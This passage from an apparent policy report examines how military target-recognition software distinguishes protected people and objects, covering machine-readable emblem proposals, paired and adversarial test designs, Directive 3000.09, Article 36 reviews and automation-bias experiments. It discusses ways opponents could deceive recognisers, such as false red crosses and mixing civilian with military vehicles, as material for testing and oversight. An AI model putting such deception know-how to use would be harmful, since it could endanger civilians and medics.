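A recogniser can only find an emblem that its sensor can detect. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres, a 50-centimetre-wide cross on an ambulance is five pixels across, and at twice the distance it is only two or three. Ordinary paint may not show at all on a thermal camera or radar. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with photographs of two British FV434 armoured vehicles, one used by engineers and the other by medics. The vehicles are hard to tell apart except by the small emblems on the medics' vehicle.

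The team, from German military institutions and with funding from the German defence ministry, proposed an emblem that works across several frequencies. The proposal has an "active" part, in which protected sites transmit a signal, and a "passive" part, in which the weapon recognises people and ordinary emblems from images. For a hospital, the active part would work as follows:

1. The hospital continuously transmits a radar signal containing its position and a secure code.
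2. An approaching weapon receives the signal, works out its own position by satellite, and asks a database whether a protected site exists at that place and whether the code is authentic.
3. The weapon sends a short-range radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital.
4. If the tag answers, the weapon abandons the attack and steers away.

The hospital might get up to 30 seconds' notice of a missile, perhaps enough for some people to leave the building. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a person could decide what to do if the weapon cannot reach the database. With a fully autonomous missile, nobody is available to decide, so someone must choose a default in advance. Accepting unverified signals as genuine lets an opponent protect an arms depot with a false transmitter and a jammer, while ignoring them lets an opponent remove a real hospital's protection with a jammer alone.

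A medic on foot cannot carry a radar transmitter. For such cases, Hinck and colleagues suggest fitting every handheld weapon in the world with an electronic tag and treating people who carry no tag as protected. Every government and arms manufacturer would have to cooperate. A fighter would also have an incentive to remove the tag from his rifle, because the attacking weapon would then treat him as a civilian.

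The passive part would use visible-light and infrared cameras to judge from posture, body temperature and context whether someone was fighting, surrendering or injured. A second network would generate misleading images to make the recognition network harder to fool. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent could still learn which postures the software treats as harmless and train fighters to adopt them. They also suggest laying out field hospitals in the shape of a cross, so that missiles that navigate by comparing the terrain with a stored map could recognise them. These are all design proposals, and the study reports no recognition rates for any of them.

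To counter misuse, the team proposes digital certificates like those that browsers use to verify websites. A trusted organisation, which the team suggests could be the ICRC, would sign each emblem and could revoke it after abuse, or revoke every emblem belonging to the offending side. Storing a certificate on a passive radio tag would be difficult, because a standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes and the tag holds about one.

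A certificate would help against disguise by making forgery much harder, but it would not help against placement, because a real hospital with a launcher beside it would still have a valid certificate. Revoking all of one side's emblems would punish its genuine medics for the conduct of its commanders. The medics would still be legally protected, but a weapon that relied on the certificate would no longer recognise them as protected. Hinck and colleagues concede that their emblem could be more tempting to misuse than a painted one, because it could halt an attack automatically. Even if a person could override the halt, the delay might give the target time to destroy the waiting weapon.

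### What the Red Cross committee is developing

The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that the organisation's "digital emblem" marks computers, servers and data belonging to hospitals and humanitarian organisations, so that hackers know the law protects these systems. Owners can use it to identify their systems and show that the marking is authentic. It does not make an ambulance recognisable to a drone, and the ICRC has stressed that it does not create new legal protection.

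The ICRC began this work with research institutions in 2020. It presented a prototype, developed with the university ETH Zurich, in Geneva on 9 July 2026. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, several national Red Cross societies have tested the prototype, but refining it will take several more years. States would also have to add the emblem to treaty law, by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or negotiating a new protocol.

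Technical standards are at an early stage too. The IETF, which develops internet standards, planned documents on requirements, architecture and a protocol, strictly in that order. The group was due to finish discussing the requirements in November 2025, but *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), which sets them out, was still circulating as a draft in July 2026. The ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, has a technical report on the subject due in January 2028, according to its *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*.

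The IETF group currently requires each emblem to identify what it marks by an internet domain name, so an emblem can mark a hospital's server but not a stretcher party. Fainchtein and colleagues say that later standards could bind an emblem to a physical object in another way, for example through a chip attached to the object.

Their requirements also reveal a weakness in the cross-frequency emblem. They reason that attackers will respect an emblem only if targets cannot fake it or detect that someone is checking it. If targets could detect a check, a military unit could display an emblem to learn when an attack was coming. In Hinck and colleagues' design, the weapon sends a radio query to the site, which reveals its approach. The 30 seconds of notice that might save patients would help the crew of a disguised air-defence battery just as much.

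The two groups also disagree about who should control emblems. Hinck and colleagues favour a central authority, while Fainchtein and colleagues rule one out because, under the law, states and other competent parties authorise the use of emblems. Decentralised control fits the existing law better, but an attacker would then have to decide whether to trust certificates issued by its enemy.

Fainchtein and colleagues want owners to be able to remove an emblem without trace if they think it makes an attack more likely. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC is more optimistic. He told Swissinfo that people may have feared in 1864 that the new red cross would draw fire to ambulances, and that the opposite proved true. That history is encouraging, but it doesn't show that emblems reduce attacks in recent wars where medical staff have decided they are safer without markings.

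Some machine-readable signals for physical objects already exist. According to Chatham House, states amended the same annex in 1996 to include light, radio and electronic identification signals. Hinck and colleagues mention radar beacons and flags visible in infrared among the existing options. These signals could help a weapon avoid a hospital if its sensors could receive them and its software could interpret them.

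### Pass-or-fail emblem tests

Armies could also test whether their software recognises the emblems that medics already use. In April 2026, Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposed that the US Department of Defense require such tests. A targeting algorithm would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. Before deployment, commanders would have to certify that the system accounted for local humanitarian organisations and civilian conditions. The ICRC would set up a working group on training data and standards, and Congress would require the department to disclose any targeting algorithm involved in an incident that harmed civilians.

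The article bases its case partly on documented strikes. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car. In November 2023, an Israeli missile in southern Lebanon killed a grandmother and three granddaughters after their family had also loaded water. In April 2024, Israeli forces struck a visibly marked convoy of the aid group World Central Kitchen. The article also states that the Department of Defense has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers.

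Its account of why these failures happened is conjecture. It describes "a very real possibility" that software matched the two cars to a pattern learned from car bombs, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot know how the targets were chosen. It also says that emblems "appear to be absent from training sets" for military models, or that the models treat them as background, but cites no data set. The public military data sets described earlier mostly fit this description, but they are weak evidence about the secret data that armies use. Athena AI is at least a partial exception. Riotact (2023), an Australian news site, quoted Boshuijzen-van Burken as saying that the software her team used could detect red cross and red crescent symbols.

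Even if the conjecture is right, a test limited to the red cross, red crescent and red crystal would not have covered these three strikes. The article mentions no emblem on either car, and the convoy carried its organisation's own logo. Fainchtein and colleagues note that most international medical charities use their own logos even when they could get permission to use the red cross. A useful test would therefore need to include the logos of organisations working in the area, which change from one war to the next, and it still would not cover a family in an unmarked car.

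An algorithm that never recommended a strike would pass the test every time, so testers would also have to report how many lawful targets it missed. An algorithm might also pass on clean, well-lit emblems but fail on muddy ones or on infrared images. Testers could compare pictures of the same vehicle with and without its emblem to find out whether the emblem changed the recommendation or the algorithm had failed to detect the vehicle.

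A rule against recommending a strike on anything that displays a protected emblem is also an absolute veto, so it gives opponents a reason to use false ones. Just Security acknowledges that opponents may misuse emblems, but answers that an enemy's crimes do not remove the attacker's duty to protect civilians. That is correct in law, but it leaves open how a tester should score an ammunition lorry with a red cross on its side. One option is to require the software to report the emblem, refer the lorry to a person, and make no recommendation until that person has investigated.

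## Acceptance tests and trials against an active opponent

An emblem test checks one function of the software. Before an army fields a recogniser, it also needs to know how the whole system performs, including the sensor, the weapon, the crew and the rules the crew follows.

### Testing the whole system

Armies usually test a new system twice. In developmental testing, engineers check the parts against the specification under controlled conditions. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the complete system in conditions meant to resemble war. Software that passes the first kind of test can still contribute to fatal errors in the field. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts how an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile in 2003 and shot it down, killing both crew. The Royal Air Force's inquiry blamed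 several factors, including the way the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation and the jet's failure to broadcast its identity. A test of the classifier alone would have covered only the first of these.

Testers also need a baseline. The US National Academies, in a study of how the Air Force tests AI, expect users to judge an AI system against how well they performed before they had it. For a recogniser, this means showing the same scenes to the analysts who do the job now. If the analysts mistake 10% of the civilian trucks in a military column for army trucks, software that mistakes 5% is an improvement, even if 5% seems high on its own.

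A test for deliberate mixing should start with a written description of what the opponent wants, what he knows about the recogniser, what he can change, and how many attempts he gets. An opponent who can repaint lorries and park them anywhere in a town, but has never seen the software, is much weaker than one who has captured a copy and can try out each paint scheme on it. Without this description, no one can tell which kind of opponent a good result applies to.

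The tester then has to score each protected class separately. A single "civilian" score could hide poor performance on ambulances if the recogniser is excellent on cars, much as the merged "vehicle" class in Liezenga and colleagues' study hid confusion between tanks and vans. The tester should also vary distance, the number of objects in view and the type of sensor in combination, because a recogniser may perform well on a crowded street at one kilometre and fail on the same street at three.

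Finally, whoever stages the scene has to record what each vehicle is and what it carries before anyone looks at the images. People label most image collections by looking at the pictures, but a disguise can fool both them and the recogniser. If the testers paint a red cross on a lorry full of ammunition, an annotator who sees only the picture labels it "ambulance", the recogniser does the same, and the test counts the recogniser's mistake as a correct answer. The record can also include people indoors, who do not appear in the images.

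### The paired test

In a paired test, the tester films the same protected object alone and then among military ones, keeping the distance, angle, light and sensor the same. Anything unusual about the object itself affects both recordings, so a difference in the results points to its surroundings.

Take an invented recogniser that labels a civilian truck military in 2% of scenes when the truck is alone and in 13% when it stands among military vehicles. Suppose that mixed scenes make up 4% of the test set and that the error rate in all the others is 2%. The average error is then

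0.04 × 13% + 0.96 × 2% = 2.44%

An army that accepts any average error below 3% would accept this recogniser. The error in mixed scenes could rise to 27% before the average reached 3%. The average also depends on how many mixed scenes the test set contains, and in a war the opponent can influence that number. If he put half of all civilian trucks beside his own vehicles, the same recogniser would err on 7.5% of all civilian trucks. A recogniser should therefore have to meet the pass mark in each kind of scene separately.

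Filming each truck both alone and among military vehicles also makes the effect of the surroundings easy to detect. Suppose the recogniser gets six of 300 trucks wrong when they are alone and 39 wrong when they are among military vehicles, with four trucks in both groups. Two trucks were then wrong only when alone, and 35 only when among military vehicles. If the surroundings made no difference, these 37 trucks should divide about evenly, and a split as uneven as 35 to 2 would occur by chance about once in 100 million trials. Even 60 trucks might be enough. If the recogniser's label changed to "military" for seven of them when they were among military vehicles, and none changed the other way, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

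A third picture of each truck, among the same number of civilian vehicles, would help explain the result. If the recogniser also errs 12% of the time there, crowding is probably the cause, and training it on pictures of military columns would not help much. If the rate stays near 2%, the military vehicles are the cause. Filming a military truck alone and then in a market would likewise show whether civilian surroundings cause misses, and filming it with and without a false red cross would show how much the disguise affects recognition.

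### How many scenes a clean result needs

Detecting a large difference takes few scenes, but demonstrating a low error rate takes many. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no error in n independent scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be no more than 5%, so that a recogniser with an error rate of p or worse would probably have been caught. Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

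To support an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the recogniser must process 299 scenes without a mistake. Supporting a rate below 0.1% requires 2,995 scenes without a mistake. The 3/n rule used earlier for false alarms approximates this calculation. If the tester decides in advance to allow one mistake, supporting the 1% claim requires 473 scenes.

A recogniser with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete 299 scenes without a mistake, and so pass, only about 22% of the time. Developers who are confident in their product will therefore want a longer test that allows a few errors.

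Each combination of conditions needs its own full set of scenes. Four protected classes, three distances, three densities and two sensors make 72 combinations, which need 21,528 scenes for the 1% claim and 215,640 for the 0.1% claim. If the true error rate were exactly 1% in every combination, three or four of the 72 would still be expected to pass the 1% test with no errors by luck. Testers can stage fewer scenes by assuming that results change smoothly with distance, or by simulating most of the scenes, but the conclusion then depends on whether the assumption holds or the simulator is accurate.

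Video seems to offer an easy way out, since ten seconds at 30 frames a second provides 300 pictures. But neighbouring frames show the same truck from nearly the same angle in the same light, so a recogniser that gets one right will probably get the rest right. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between frames of the same clip. A clip of m frames is worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent pictures. With 300 frames and a correlation of 0.9, that comes to 1.1. Even at 0.5, it is only two. The same caution applies to filming one minibus in 299 streets, which says a good deal about streets and little about minibuses. The honest unit to count is usually the separately staged scene with a different vehicle in it.

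### When the tester looks for failures

The formula assumes that the tester draws scenes at random from the population that the recogniser will meet in use. An adaptive tester breaks this assumption. He studies each error, changes the scene to provoke more, and tries again, as an opponent would. If he finds errors in 30 of 100 scenes, 30% is not an estimate of the recogniser's error rate in use, because he based later scenes on earlier ones that had looked promising. If he finds no errors in 299 scenes, the result shows only that this tester, with his knowledge, materials and time, did not find a weakness, not that the error rate is below 1%.

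A random test can easily miss the kind of failure an opponent looks for. Suppose the recogniser fails on 0.3% of scenes, all of them showing civilian trucks with long pipes on the roof. A random test of 299 scenes would have about a 41% chance of finding no failures. An opponent who learned about the pipes could make the recogniser fail whenever he liked.

The two methods work best together:

1. An adaptive tester looks for failures under the written description of the opponent, with a fixed budget of attempts.
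2. When he finds one, the team describes the type of scene in general terms, such as "civilian trucks with long loads on the roof".
3. Other staff stage fresh scenes of that type, chosen at random, and measure the error rate. The sample-size formula is valid again, but only for that type of scene.
4. After the developers have repaired the fault, a tester who took no part in the repair begins a new search.

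The last step is necessary because a repair may cover only the examples that prompted it. The number of attempts before the first failure is also worth reporting. If it rises from 10 to 500 after the repair, the opponent now finds it harder to cause a failure, but nobody can calculate from that the chance that a given bus will be mistaken for a target.

Rearranging real vehicles takes hours, which limits how many arrangements a tester can try. Searching in simulation is much faster, but a weakness found this way may not exist in the real world. Reifschneider, working on boats, and van Lier and colleagues, working on vehicles, both applied their patterns digitally, so a physical trial would have to confirm that the patterns work. A sensible compromise is to search in simulation and then stage the most damaging scenes with real vehicles.

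### Two public trials

Militaries and companies publish very little about how their recognisers perform, and the two best-known public examples involve no opponent. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes one of them, a presentation in October 2020 at which an executive of a military sensor company boasted that its targeting algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In his video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

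Sellers normally choose footage that makes the product look good, so an error this plain suggests that nobody had checked the video for mistakes about people. The example supports little more than that, because the article does not name the company or say how many errors there were. "Target" may also have meant only something for an operator to look at, which would make the mistake less serious.

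The other example is a US Air Force test of an experimental recogniser. Major General Daniel Simpson described it in 2021, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The software had learned from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The Air Force then tested it on data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson, who blamed the training data, said the software was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time."

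The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test doesn't show which change reduced accuracy. Simpson did not say how many images the test used or what counted as accurate. Air Force Times has since described the 25% as accuracy in "real conditions", which goes further than his account. The test does show that small changes can ruin a recogniser's accuracy, and any opponent can influence the angle from which a drone views a launcher by choosing where to park it. According to Defense One, the fault is hard to repair because pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from many angles are much scarcer than pictures of pedestrians, so developers increasingly train on artificial images.

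### Confidence and abstention

The gap between Simpson's two figures shows that the recogniser was poorly calibrated, meaning its confidence did not match how often it was right. Simpson did not make clear whether 90% was the software's average confidence or the share of cases in which it was sure. Overconfidence is dangerous in itself because a low confidence score is often the only warning a user gets that a label may be wrong.

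Calibration can also look perfect on average but be poor in scenes that mix protected and military objects. Suppose a recogniser assigns 90% confidence to 1,000 labels, 960 in ordinary scenes and 40 in mixed ones. If 883 of the ordinary labels and 17 of the mixed ones are right, overall accuracy is exactly 90%, but accuracy in mixed scenes is only 42.5%. Testers therefore need to check calibration separately for each condition, as they do with errors.

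Well-calibrated software can abstain by giving no label when its confidence is low. The table shows what abstention might achieve in the earlier example of an invented recogniser and 300 civilian trucks among military vehicles.

| | Labelled civilian | Labelled military | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must always answer | 261 | 39 | 0 |
| May abstain | 188 | 12 | 100 |

The developer could now report an error rate of 6%, since 12 of the 200 labels are wrong. But someone still has to decide about the other 100 trucks, which are the hard ones. If a human reviewer mistakes 20 of them for military vehicles, the complete system makes 32 errors instead of 39, a much smaller gain than the 6% suggests. An opponent who only wants to delay the attacker may also be satisfied with scenes that the system leaves unlabelled, so a test report should give abstentions alongside false positives and misses.

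Abstention would probably have done little to improve the recogniser Simpson described, because withholding low-confidence labels cannot remove high-confidence errors.

### Retesting after an update

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. An update can make a recogniser better on average but worse in some conditions it had already passed, as happened in simulated snow when van Woerden and colleagues retrained one of their models. Repeating 21,528 staged scenes after every update is hardly practical, but testers can replay stored recordings through the new version and stage fresh scenes only for what the update was meant to change. Stored recordings become less reliable as a test over time, because developers who keep choosing the version that scores best on them will gradually fit the software to those recordings. Testers should therefore keep some scenes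 hidden from the developers.

The software's job can also change while the software stays the same. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, states that the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the change happens, trials in which analysts examined every suggestion before any action will provide little evidence of how the same recogniser performs when people only watch and interrupt.

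Pressure for speed works against retesting. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release reposted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes new rules for counter-drone weapons. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and officials must treat delay as a risk in itself. This is reasonable where nothing relevant has changed, but an opponent can create a new risk without any change to the system, for example by flying drones that look like a courier company's. The release does not make clear whether this would count as a material change.

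### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It lists decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure, and requires AI components to withstand adversarial attacks. These requirements apply to both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected.

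The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked against adaptive adversaries. The new text requires "sufficient confidence" instead, which Paul Scharre calls a softer requirement in his notes for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The language is softer, but no finite number of trials could ensure this kind of performance. A requirement for confidence could be stricter if it came with a number, such as 95% confidence in an error rate below 1%. The directive gives no number and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

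The directive also omits most of what a test for mixing needs. Before development begins, reviewers must verify that the design "accounts for risks to non-targets", but the directive doesn't list protected classes or require results by type of scene. Just Security's proposed emblem test would fill part of that gap. The directive also doesn't specify whether "practicable countermeasures" include unlawful ones. They ought to, since an opponent can cheaply paint a false red cross.

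A Pentagon directive requires approval from three senior officials before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and again before it is fielded, with exceptions for certain defensive and non-lethal weapons. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithm, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. If only the opponent's methods change, the directive does not require a new senior review, but it does require monitoring for changes in the operational environment that make more testing necessary. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes a legislative provision that requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver within 30 days.

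Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, but they still have to pass the tests. A drone whose software finds and ranks targets counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the target. The directive does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system, which may exclude programs that only suggest targets to an analyst.

The boundary between the two kinds of weapon is unclear when military targets are mixed with protected people and objects. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as all tanks of one model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) imagines a brigade launching a swarm of drones at a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether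 the drones may now search for them one by one. If the cover is a town, the recogniser has to pick out tanks among civilian vehicles, which is much harder than the task the operator had in mind, so a realistic trial would let the tanks scatter.

Outsiders cannot check how strictly the Pentagon applies any of this. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that the Pentagon, when asked about the process, said it could not comment on any particular weapon. There is good reason to keep test results secret, since an opponent could exploit a recogniser's known failures, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how demanding the tests were.

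### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews, although more than 170 have joined the treaty. The United States and Israel have not joined but still review weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it.

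Buchan argues that software counts as a means of warfare, and so needs legal review, if it helps people identify enemy forces, even when people make the final decision. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so recognition software that only advises people could fall outside both its legal review and Directive 3000.09.

The treaty doesn't prescribe an error rate or a particular test. Reviewers are lawyers, and they have to understand the test results well enough to judge them. Buchan warns that a good record of distinguishing soldiers from civilians may be luck if nobody can explain how the software does it. His examples of interference include altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. In his view, the technical experts must convince the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the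 reviewers may have to restrict the weapon to defensive tasks, stable surroundings or direct human control, or reject it if no restriction is adequate.

A paired test would be particularly useful to these reviewers because the treaty requires them to consider the circumstances of use. A lawyer cannot base a condition on an average error of 2.44%. Given error rates of 2% for trucks alone and 13% for trucks among military vehicles, the lawyer might allow a commander to use the recogniser on an open road but not where civilian and military traffic mix. That condition would be weaker than it sounds because the opponent can bring civilian traffic onto the road after the attack has begun.

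Lawyers disagree about when an update requires a new review. Buchan thinks only material changes do, such as allowing defensive software to pursue an enemy into its own networks, but not making a drone lighter to save fuel. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan's test is easier to administer, but it doesn't suit a retrained recogniser well, because the weapon has the same purpose and parts as before and nobody knows whether its errors have changed materially until it is tested again.

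### The pending update and the testing staff

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, so the update was due in early September. A few news searches up to early December found no new text, but that is weak evidence that none exists. The 2023 version requires developmental and operational testing of AI components but, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports, does not cover specific testing protocols for AI.

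The Pentagon has also fallen behind on its Responsible AI strategy, which the directive tells developers to follow and which contains the department's definition of "robust AI". According to UA.News' *GAO*, which relays a Defense News article, 29 of the strategy's 64 actions were still incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from the end of 2024 until August 2025.

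Those findings come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (October 2026) described the GAO's survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment. Without monitoring, an army is unlikely to notice that an opponent has found a weakness. However, ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

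The division that teaches developers about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon did not expect to fill the rest. Its staff only advise; independent testing is the job of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets the standards for realistic trials under the directive and approves test plans for the largest programmes. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

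Other parts of the Pentagon may take over some of the work. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth began Project Agincourt, a plan for a military command devoted to autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that the department's new office for unmanned systems will handle developmental testing, and that a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. The task force will know what soldiers need and can run trials quickly. But its responsibility for deploying the weapons could conflict with its role in testing them, because a good adaptive tester keeps finding reasons to delay deployment.

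## Experiments with human reviewers

Many armies have a person check a recogniser's suggestions before anyone fires. How well this protects civilians depends on the share of the software's errors that the reviewer rejects, which *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) calls the "detection rate". Suppose the software wrongly flags 2% of protected objects as military. If the reviewer rejects 80% of those false flags, 0.4% of protected objects remain on the target list. If time pressure cuts the detection rate to 30%, 1.4% remain.

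The calculation is valid only if the detection rate comes from the same kind of scene as the errors. In the next example, the software again flags 20 of 1,000 protected objects, but most of them are in haze. The reviewer rejects 80% of the false flags in clear pictures and 20% of those in hazy ones.

| View | Protected objects | Wrongly flagged | Rejected by the reviewer | Still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
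| Clear | 900 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Hazy | 100 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 7 | 13 |

The final error rate is 1.3%, over three times what an army would expect if it had tested its reviewers only on clear pictures. The haze affects both the reviewer and the software because they work from the same image.

### Deference to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, the participant then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change the answer. The researchers made this advice right or wrong at random.

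Participants switched their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, including changes from wrong to right. In rounds with AI advice, people who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with some knowledge and fell to 16% among those who knew most. But participants got only 53% of the practice aircraft right with no time limit, when guessing would have given 50%, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

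*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice in those rounds was wrong, the cadets changed a right answer to match it an estimated 8.3% of the time, and the civilians 18.2%. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, which appear to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong.

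Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which participants had already given the answer the AI then recommended.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a tested adviser more is usually sensible, but a recogniser may have passed its tests on scenes that no opponent had arranged. Reviewers who know only that it passed could trust it too much in mixed scenes.

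Participants deferred far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each showing whether the place contained enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer, with no time limit, before deciding whether to fire a missile.

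| | 135 people at a university | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robots had introduced themselves as fallible, and the researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

Participants in this task had nothing to check their answers against once the symbol was gone, whereas the cadets had a guide. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but Holbrook and colleagues' confidence ratings support this explanation. Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100, compared with about 49 for those who changed it. A good disguise leaves a reviewer similarly unsure. The harder aircraft rounds, in which one identifying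 feature was hidden, would have been the most informative about disguise, but Kahn and colleagues left them out of their error analysis because nobody could verify the answers by eye.

Agreement can also mislead people. When the robot agreed with them, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident, even though the robot's opinion was random. If a disguise fools both the software and the reviewer, the reviewer may likewise take the software's agreement as confirmation.

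### Distrust, rare errors and fatigue

In both experiments the advice was wrong about half the time. An army is unlikely to field software that inaccurate, but reviewers may be less likely to catch each error that more accurate software makes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

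In the earlier example of launchers on an open plain, a reviewer who approved every alarm without looking would be right 98% of the time. After the opponent moves the launchers into a city, where most alarms are false, a reviewer with months of experience on the plain may keep approving alarms. He may be slow to notice the change because he seldom learns which approvals were mistaken.

Once people notice a system's errors, they may also start rejecting its correct identifications. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, review earlier experiments on this "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms make people slower to act on real ones. Mistakes on easy targets are especially damaging, and in one experiment they reduced trust even though the system made no mistakes on hard targets. An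 opponent could therefore benefit from causing obvious errors, even if reviewers rejected every one.

Distrust of an automated system can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested people on an actual target recognition task. Seventy adults from a Canadian university community searched sonar images for mines, and half of the images contained one. In some blocks, participants could use the judgements of a recogniser that was right on 83% of images. It raised false alarms on 12% of the empty images in one block and 24% in another. Participants were right 81–82% of the time with the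 recogniser and 84% in a later block without it, so practised people gained nothing from a recogniser about as accurate as they were.

When the recogniser raised more false alarms, participants who did not know its false-alarm rate also became more willing to report mines. Those who knew the rate applied a more consistent standard for reporting them and trusted the recogniser more. Armies could easily tell reviewers how often the software makes mistakes, but the last measured rate may be out of date when protected people and objects are deliberately mixed with military ones.

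Smith and colleagues studied 36 active-duty personnel with formal training in finding threats on the seabed. The personnel searched sonar images while staying awake for more than 24 hours, with software that marked possible targets but missed some and raised false alarms. Their detection held steady in the sessions with the software, but they trusted the software less, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. A tired reviewer might therefore still catch most errors but be worse at judging which approvals need a second look.

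People also tend to stop searching too soon when targets are rare. They may stop after finding one target, or assume that the software has marked them all. An analyst checking a courtyard for bystanders could assume there were no others if the software had already drawn boxes around three people.

Changing how software presents its suggestions can reduce some of these errors. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), wrong computer marks led people to report more cancers that were not there, but people made fewer false reports overall with an interactive version than when marks appeared automatically. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. Thinking first is unlikely to be enough, since participants in both the aircraft and drone experiments had already committed to an answer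 before the advice arrived.

### From students to trained crews

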